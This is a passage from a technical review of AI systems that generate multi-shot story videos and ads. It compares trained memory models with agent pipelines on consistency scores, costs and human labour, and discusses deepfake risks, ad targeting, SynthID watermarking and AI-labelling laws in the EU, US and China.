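Joint generation can only produce videos that fit into one pass. Other trained models generate one shot at a time and carry selected material forward. *OneStory* (2025) describes a model that picks the relevant frames from all the earlier shots, then compresses them according to their importance. *Memento* (2026) adds a second training task, in which the model has to reconstruct a story's subjects from its memory, so that the memory retains the details that identify them.

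StoryMem combines the two routes. Zhang and colleagues kept Wan 2.2 and trained a small add-on of about 0.7 billion weights on 400,000 five-second clips, using other clips with similar content as the memory. They didn't need long multi-shot videos, which are scarce.

The add-on lets the generator use keyframes from earlier shots. The generator normally numbers the frames of a clip 0, 1, 2 and so on. StoryMem gives the keyframes negative numbers with gaps between them, so three keyframes become −15, −10 and −5. The generator can then treat them as separate earlier moments instead of the frames just before the new clip.

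After each shot, the system selects frames that differ enough from those already in memory and discards blurred or unattractive ones. It keeps the first three keyframes permanently and replaces later ones as it adds new ones. Choosing frames by content matters because new characters can enter partway through a shot. When the researchers always stored a shot's first frame instead, the system lost track of a professor who appeared later in the shot.

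The memory contains pictures but no record of who is in them. In one failed example, a boy named Sheldon sits in a classroom full of older children, and the later shots show a different boy. Describing his bow tie and plaid shirt in every prompt improved the result. Repeating such details is a task for a planning agent. The failure is consistent with Miao and colleagues' hidden-apple tests, in which StoryMem scored well below a system that wrote down the current state.

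JoyAI-Echo-1.5, from the Chinese retailer JD, is the largest of the trained systems covered here. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* that it generates picture and sound together. For each earlier shot in its memory, it stores one frame and all the speech, with music and background noise filtered out, so a character can keep the same face and voice.

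The developers trained the memory on clips of the same person in different scenes, clothes and lighting, so the model couldn't succeed by copying a previous frame and had to learn what stays the same about a person. This training probably helps less with keeping outfits consistent. If Ines wore her green scarf in only some of the training clips, the model would learn that the scarf isn't part of her, and the prompt would have to mention it.

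Duan and colleagues also prepared the model for its own mistakes. In a later stage, they trained a faster version to imitate the original, giving the faster one damaged memory frames and the original clean ones. The faster version thus learned to make a good shot from flawed memory frames. A²RD instead tries to keep flawed frames out of the memory.

The main test covered 100 stories and 3,000 shots, or about five minutes per story at ten seconds a shot. JoyAI-Echo-1.5 scored 0.794 for keeping characters consistent, compared with 0.749 for StoryMem and 0.664 for LTX-2.5, a generator that started each shot from the last frame of the previous one. People also compared JoyAI-Echo-1.5 with HappyOyster, a commercial system that generates long stories directly. For memory and identity, they preferred JoyAI-Echo-1.5 in 24.8 percent of comparisons and HappyOyster in 15.7 percent, and judged the rest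 similar. Duan and colleagues also show a single ten-minute story, about a wartime evacuation.

JoyAI-Echo-1.5's scores reflect both the trained generator and a "Director Agent", which planned the shots and selected the memories in all the main results. The published comparison has no version without the agent, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Trained models against agents

The main comparisons in Google's papers leave out HoloCine and StoryMem. Three other tests compare HoloCine with StoryDiffusion, a method that generates consistent keyframes, which Wan 2.2 then animates. Since HoloCine was also built from Wan 2.2, these tests come close to comparing joint generation with a keyframe pipeline. All three measure similarity between ViCLIP vectors, but the one in *HoloCine* includes only pairs of shots with the same character.

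| Test | HoloCine | StoryDiffusion and Wan | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HoloCine*, 100 prompts | 0.751 | 0.736 | – |
| *StoryMem*, 30 stories | 0.463 | 0.460 | StoryMem: 0.507 |
| *ViMax*, 35 stories | 0.527 | 0.527 | ViMax with Wan: 0.532 |

HoloCine's lead is small in its developers' own test and almost disappears in the other two. ViMax beats HoloCine by less than 1 percent using Wan and by 5.7 percent using Veo, so most of ViMax's published lead comes from the better generator. This still favours agents, because ViMax can switch to Veo without retraining. HoloCine's developers would have to train a new model, and they could base it on Veo only if Google gave them access to its weights.

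In the *ViMax* study, people preferred ViMax's consistency to StoryDiffusion's in 80 percent of comparisons and to HoloCine's in 63 percent. This suggests that HoloCine's videos looked more consistent to people than StoryDiffusion's, even though the two have the same automatic score.

The human ratings are also mixed on how well the two approaches handle longer stories. Across all the criteria, people preferred ViMax to HoloCine 72 percent of the time for stories of 8 to 10 shots, but only 54 percent for stories of 12 to 16. HoloCine should have struggled more with the longer stories, since many of them exceed the 13 shots in its training samples. But the study was small. The percentages correspond to two judgments per story, although *ViMax* describes three, so the figure for the longer stories is based on 46 judgments per criterion.

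StoryMem has the clearest lead over HoloCine, at 9.4 percent on the automatic measure. In a user study, people preferred StoryMem's consistency in 45 percent of comparisons and HoloCine's in 13 percent, with the rest tied. StoryMem also kept more of the original generator's image quality. That generator, Wan, scored 0.645 for aesthetics when it made every shot separately, compared with 0.613 for StoryMem and 0.565 for HoloCine. Zhang and colleagues argue that large-scale training on multi-shot video often lowers image quality, and a small add-on seems to reduce the loss.

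Agents have practical advantages that these scores don't measure. A team without the computers to train a video model can still use an agent, and a person can read the plan, change the third shot and leave the others alone. But the system depends on companies that may change their models without notice, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. An agent also can't overcome the generator's limits. In one of their examples, the keyframe showed a person on a treadmill, and the generator made the person run off it.

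### Training the director instead

WeVisCut instead trains a language model to make editing decisions. The system turns a narration script into an edited video by finding existing footage, adding speech and music, and filling in graphics templates. Mu, Weng and colleagues trained the model, a version of Qwen3.5 with nine billion weights, on the examples recovered from 3,750 finished videos.

The model first learned to imitate the recorded steps, which raised the share of successfully completed videos from 70 to 88 percent. It then practised on its own, with a stronger model correcting some of its failures. In the last stage, the training program returned to the same point in a production, tried several next steps and finished each version in the same way. If version i earned a reward Rᵢ, its advantage over the alternatives was

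Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Training made steps with a positive advantage more likely. Here the alternatives share everything that came before, so a better result says something about that particular step. This is a more direct answer to the credit assignment problem than Co-Director's bandit, which has only the scores of whole productions. It would be harder to use with generated footage, since every alternative would need new clips and their random noise would affect the result.

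On 100 test scripts, the trained model averaged 90.5 out of 100, compared with 74.5 before training and 89.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 using the same tools. The trained model and Claude Opus 5 differed by at most 1.3 points on any of the five measures, which is within the usual variation between runs. WeVisCut generated 2,377 tokens (pieces of text) per minute of successfully finished video, while Claude Opus 5 generated 78,763, about 33 times as many.

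The result suggests that a small specialized model can replace a large general one as director, at least for this kind of editing. It doesn't show that the model could keep Ines's face the same, because WeVisCut has no video generator. Its measure of long-range consistency covers whether later shots are free of defects and use varied material. People rated WeVisCut well above two other editing systems but didn't compare it with Claude Opus 5, so the claim that it is comparable to Claude Opus 5 depends on the automatic scores.

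A trained director can also work with generated footage. *The Script is All You Need* (2026) describes a system in which one trained agent turns dialogue into a detailed script, and a second agent uses existing video models to generate the video from it.

### What longer generations leave to the agents

If a generator can produce a minute of video with several cuts in one run, a ten-minute film needs 10 runs and 9 joins instead of 75 eight-second clips and 74 joins. Sora 2 could already follow instructions for several shots in one video when the HoloCine team tested it in 2025. *Echo-Infinity* (2026) describes a model with a learned memory that generates video continuously while the prompt changes. Its developers tested it on 60-second stories with a new prompt every ten seconds.

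Such models do much of the work of matching neighbouring shots, so an agent no longer has to draw a keyframe for every cut, plan the last frame of each segment or generate a camera move just to get a second view of a room. Huang and colleagues expect this change and suggest that future agent systems should manage visual memory across scenes and leave short-range consistency to the generator. ViMax improved Wan's score by 0.105 but the stronger Veo's by only 0.057, which fits this expectation, although two generators are too few to establish a trend.

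Even with longer runs, a system still needs a memory between them. The pot in the A²RD story is out of sight for ten segments, or about 80 seconds, so it could disappear in one minute-long run and return in another. A person or a program also has to decide what happens in the story and keep track of the consequences, such as the water in HoloCine's glass.

The Director Agent in JoyAI-Echo-1.5 directs a generator that already has a memory. It writes the screenplay and labels each pair of neighbouring shots as a change of scene, an ordinary cut or one continuous action. The label determines what the generator receives, so a new scene starts without the old background and a continuous action starts from the previous shot's last frame. The agent also separates lasting facts, such as a character's coat, from temporary ones, such as a wet sleeve, and keeps rejected shots out of the memory. A user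 can stop the production to change a prompt or choose a different reference picture.

Longer runs make errors harder for the agents to correct. If the seventh of twelve shots is wrong, a system that makes shots separately can redo that one, but a model that generates all twelve together may have to start again. Suppose each shot has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, and a checker finds every error. Making the shots separately takes an average of 12.6 attempts to get twelve good ones. All twelve are right in only 54 percent of joint runs, so joint generation takes an average of about 22 shots. To match separate generation, it would need a lower error rate or a way to hold the good shots fixed while the model redoes the bad one.

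## Cost, human work and the labelling of the result

Every retry, extra candidate and check uses another call to a model, and companies charge for most of those calls. According to *CANVAS*, the system can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, because the demanding computation runs on hosted models. The running cost therefore depends mainly on how many calls a system makes and how much video it generates.

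### Model calls for a storyboard

The CANVAS researchers estimate the number of calls for one storyboard as

1 + C + S(1 + 3K)

where C is the number of characters that need a reference picture, S is the number of shots and K is the number of candidates for each shot. With two characters, five shots and three candidates, the total is 1 + 2 + 5 × 10 = 53 calls. Story2Board, which makes one image per shot, needs five. Story-Iter would need about ten extra passes over the story to make as many calls as CANVAS.

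The 53 calls include 15 candidate pictures, of which CANVAS keeps five. With one candidate per shot, the formula gives 23 calls, so the extra candidates account for more than half of the total. In the tests, they improved characters much more than backgrounds, so a user who cares mostly about stable backgrounds could save money by generating fewer.

The number of calls grows in proportion to the length of the story. A ten-minute film with two characters and 75 shots would take 753 calls, compared with 75 for generating one image per shot. The total cost may be less than ten times as high, because a call to answer a question about an image may cost less than a call to generate one.

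### What the video costs

Video generators usually charge by the second. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*, says that Google's documentation lists Veo 3.1 at $0.40 per second, but that another Google page lists a flat $0.40 per video. The price per second is more plausible. Opper, which resells access to AI models, lists Veo 3.1 at $0.40 per second with sound and $0.20 without, and The Decoder (2025) reported the same prices for the earlier Veo 3.

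Co-Director's ads last 12 seconds, so four runs produce 48 seconds of finished video. Veo 3.1 makes clips of four, six or eight seconds, according to *Video generation*, a product page from the reseller Zalify, so a three-second shot requires a four-second clip. Four shots therefore require buying at least 16 seconds of video per run, or 64 seconds for all four runs.

The table gives estimates at these prices. It also includes A²RD, which makes up to six eight-second clips for each segment.

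| Production | Seconds generated | Cost without sound | Cost with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Director, one run | 16 | $3.20 | $6.40 |
| Co-Director, four runs | 64 | $12.80 | $25.60 |
| Co-Director, all 36 combinations | 576 | $115.20 | $230.40 |
| A²RD, one segment | 48 | $9.60 | $19.20 |
| A²RD, 80 segments (about ten minutes) | 3,840 | $768 | $1,536 |

Co-Director makes its own voiceover and music, so it could use silent clips, which makes about $13 the more relevant estimate for one ad. That estimate excludes the cost of the language model, speech, music and images. If the keyframe loop used all three retries and redrew every frame each time, it would make 16 keyframes per run, or 64 over four runs.

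At these prices, the missing test of all 36 combinations would cost about $115 per product in silent footage.

### How long A²RD takes

Do and colleagues estimate that A²RD's language-model calls cost less than $0.50 per segment, an overhead they call insignificant. Their figure excludes the extra pictures and clips. Five additional eight-second clips would cost $8 without sound, at least 16 times as much as the language-model calls.

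A²RD stops early if a segment's average score reaches 9 out of 10, so the table shows the maximum. In the paper's tests, the average score for clips was 8.5 after two rounds of refinement, so many segments probably reached that maximum.

Do and colleagues compare A²RD's running time with that of VideoMemory, which makes one attempt at each segment. Per segment, they count 12 extra language-model calls of up to 10 seconds each, two extra image-model calls of up to 30 seconds each and two extra video-model calls of up to two minutes each. They estimate the extra time at under 7.2 minutes per segment, or under 9.6 hours for a video of 80 segments.

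The paper's own formulas give a higher figure for the extra time. When every segment has a planned last frame, A²RD makes 26 language-model calls per segment and VideoMemory makes two. The difference is 24 calls instead of 12, which adds nine minutes per segment. This calculation assumes three rounds of generation, but the limit of six clips per segment implies two rounds of three clips each. With two rounds, the formulas give just under five extra minutes per segment.

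With three rounds and the slowest response times, the ten-minute video would take about 16 hours to generate. A²RD-Par, which generates all the segments in parallel, would take about five hours. Both estimates assume that the provider can process several requests at once without delay.

Do and colleagues argue that the extra time is reasonable because a person who checked each segment, rewrote its prompt and regenerated the segment would need tens of minutes. They don't report measuring that time. The comparison also assumes that the person and the system would accept the same result.

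### Which decisions stay with people

Co-Director makes most of the decisions a small advertising team would make, from the message and story to the choice between the finished videos. The user supplies only the brief, logo and product pictures. A²RD can work from a short prompt, while CANVAS needs a description of every shot.

*Co-Director* does not describe a step where a person approves the script or keyframes before money is spent on generating video. The CANVAS researchers list as future work a version that lets users refine scenes and characters during the process. For now, a user who dislikes the result can change the brief and start again, or edit the finished video by hand.

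A person also has to check whether an ad is true. In the first Foo-Family run, the orchestrator specified on-screen text with "factual evidence of safety ratings and door clearance measurements", but safety ratings are not among the six items in a brief. For a real car, somebody would have to supply the correct numbers or remove the text, since a language model could easily invent the figures.

The pictures can also misrepresent a product. One of the sample ads shows a caddy's uniform staying crisp and dry on a golf course in Panama, in 91-degree heat and 90 percent humidity. A filmed ad would require a real uniform, but the generator draws whatever the storyboard describes, so the footage is no evidence of how the fabric performs. None of the storyline loop's criteria covers whether the product works as shown.

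The advertiser also remains responsible for rights. People checking the product pictures for Song and colleagues' benchmark had some remade because the designs looked too much like existing products. The published criteria for storylines and keyframes don't include such a check, so a company using the system would need its own. It would also need permission to use any logo, photograph or likeness it uploads.

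### A feature film made with AI

*Hell Grind* (2026), an action fantasy that the AI video company Higgsfield made to promote its platform, shows how much work people may still put into a long AI-generated film. According to CGMagazine's *Meet Hell Grind, The First Feature Film*, the filmmakers used two of Higgsfield's own models and the video generator Seedance 2.0, so the film does not test Google's methods.

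Screen Daily reports the company's figures. The film lasts 95 minutes and cost less than $500,000. A team of 15 directors, cinematographers and editors produced it in about two weeks, although the filmmakers had developed the idea and script over several years. For the first 25 minutes, they generated 16,181 videos and kept 253 shots, or one in 64.

Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* says computing accounted for $400,000 of the Higgsfield film's total cost of about $500,000. It notes that Higgsfield showed the film at a side event near the Cannes festival, not in the festival itself, and says it is hard to know how far to trust the company's other claims. The figure of $50 million for a comparable conventional film is Higgsfield's own estimate.

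If the rest of the film needed as many attempts as the opening, the team generated about 61,000 videos, or 4,400 a day for two weeks. The computing cost works out to about $4,200 per finished minute. At the prices above, generating video with A²RD costs at most about $70 to $145 per minute. The two productions used different models and aimed at different standards, but the number of attempts probably explains part of the difference in cost. A²RD makes at most six clips per segment, and Co-Director makes four versions of an ad.

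The agents stop when a shot passes a model judge's check or the allowance runs out, whereas the filmmakers could keep going until they liked the shot, so the tenfold difference doesn't mean that the agents are ten times better at getting a shot right. Alex Mashrabov, Higgsfield's chief executive, told Screen Daily that "there is definitely a feeling of a slot machine". Some shots with several characters took hundreds of attempts before the positions and actions made sense. An agent that rejected the obvious failures could save people a lot of viewing, even if a director still made the final choice.

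Smaller productions follow a similar pattern. Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, reports that the filmmaker Kévin Mendiboure spent 242 hours on the short film *Catacombs*, or about four and a half minutes for each of its 3,229 generated shots. Song and colleagues mention much larger film projects by Google DeepMind and the director Darren Aronofsky that had a creative team of 200 people.

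A film can be cheap and quick to make without appealing to audiences. Barlow (2026) saw *Hell Grind* at its London premiere and concluded in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in two weeks* that Hollywood could stop panicking for now. But Chuck Russell, a director whose company has a partnership with Higgsfield, told Screen Daily that he found the characters charming.

### Misinformation and fabricated evidence

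The CANVAS researchers warn that better consistency could make synthetic content more realistic and help people produce misinformation, deepfakes and fabricated visual evidence. A deepfake is a generated or altered recording that appears to show a real person or event.

Viewers may recognise a fake video by inconsistencies between shots, such as a protest scene in which the shop fronts and the number of police cars change from clip to clip. A system that stores the street and reuses it in every shot would remove that clue. CANVAS also accepts a reference picture of each character, and its method works the same way whether the person is real or invented. Preventing abuse would depend on the image and video models rejecting the request, or on the company that runs the system.

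These are expected risks. The researchers tested whether storyboards were consistent but did not test whether people mistook them for recordings of real events. Anyone with editing skills can already make a convincing fake, so a useful test would measure how much time CANVAS saves them and how many more viewers believe the fakes they make with it.

### Advertising to very small groups

Co-Director makes it cheap to produce a different ad for each group of customers. One scenario in its benchmark advertises dry dog food to male officers aged 18 to 24 in Brussels who are interested in feeding police dogs. Few companies would pay for a conventional shoot aimed at so few people. The silent footage for each ad costs about $13, so footage for 100 such groups would cost roughly $1,300, excluding the other model calls and any human checks.

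The experiments show that the system can adapt an ad to a described group of customers. Human raters gave its ads 4.41 out of 5 for fit with that group, compared with 4.20 for Veo working directly from the brief. The difference is modest, and the ratings measure whether an ad looks suitable, not whether it persuades anyone. AgenticGen's small gains in clicks and conversions on TikTok came from training on viewers' behaviour in general, so they don't show that narrower targeting works better.

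Several harmful effects are plausible but untested. An advertiser could make one claim to young men and a contradictory one to older women, and neither group would see the other's ad. Regulators, journalists and the people who check ads before publication would find hundreds of versions harder to review than one. The checkers' wages could soon exceed the cost of generating the footage.

Stereotyping is another risk. The benchmark's judge penalizes generic ads and rewards casting, settings and tone tailored to a customer's gender, age, location and interests. A system optimized to score well could learn to present every woman over 50 in Osaka in much the same way. Song and colleagues included unconventional customers partly to expose such biases, but their main results combine these customers with the stereotypical ones, so readers can't tell from the scores whether the system treats both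 equally well.

### What a SynthID watermark marks

Google adds SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to video from Veo. The watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels of each frame, which people can't see but a trained detector can recognize. Google also marks generated pictures and sound. A positive result from the detector indicates that a model using SynthID produced the material. It doesn't identify the person who made the video or show whether its contents are true.

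Google designed its SynthID watermark to survive common changes such as cropping, filters, compression and a different frame rate, but acknowledges that extreme manipulation can defeat it. Joining Veo clips should do little harm, because the watermark is in each clip's frames and is designed to survive the compression that occurs when the edited video is saved. Since December 2025, users of Google's Gemini app have been able to upload a short video and see which parts of the picture or sound contain SynthID.

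A video without a SynthID watermark may still be AI-generated. In some of the A²RD tests, a Google model drew the still pictures and Wan or LTX-Video generated the footage. Those generators produce new pixels, so a watermark in the starting picture may not carry over into the clip. A detector might then find nothing in the video, even though Google's models planned it and drew its first frame. It might also find nothing in a film made entirely with another company's generator, unless that company had adopted SynthID too.

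Some companies also attach signed information about a file's origin, using a standard called C2PA. This can record more than a watermark can, including which tools people used to edit the file. However, it is stored as metadata, which a program can easily lose or remove when saving a new copy.

### Disclosure rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides the duty to label AI-generated video between two parties. The provider of a generator must mark its output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect its artificial origin. A business or other professional user who publishes a deepfake must tell the audience that it is artificial. SynthID's watermark could help Google with the first duty but can't fulfil the second, because viewers can't see it.

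The Act's definition of a deepfake covers videos of existing people, objects, places or events that would falsely appear authentic. A realistic ad for a real car could qualify even if the driver is invented. The publisher of an obviously artistic or fictional work still has to disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in the credits.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable mark. The deadline for an older generator such as Veo 3.1 depends on the final version of that change. The Commission didn't propose a similar delay for people who publish deepfakes.

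The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, but some states do. California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure in generated pictures, video and sound, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. State lawmakers postponed its start to 2 August 2026.

Starting 9 June 2026, New York requires anyone who produces an ad and knows that it contains a "synthetic performer" to disclose this conspicuously. The term means a generated figure that looks like a human performer but isn't recognizable as a particular real one. Most of the people in Co-Director's ads fit this definition. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Ads for films and other expressive works are exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself.

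China has required both visible and hidden labels since 1 September 2025. A generated video that could mislead the public must have a clear notice on its opening screen and hidden information in its file identifying the service that made it. An advertiser who publishes the same Co-Director video in Paris, New York and Shanghai therefore can't rely on the watermark alone.
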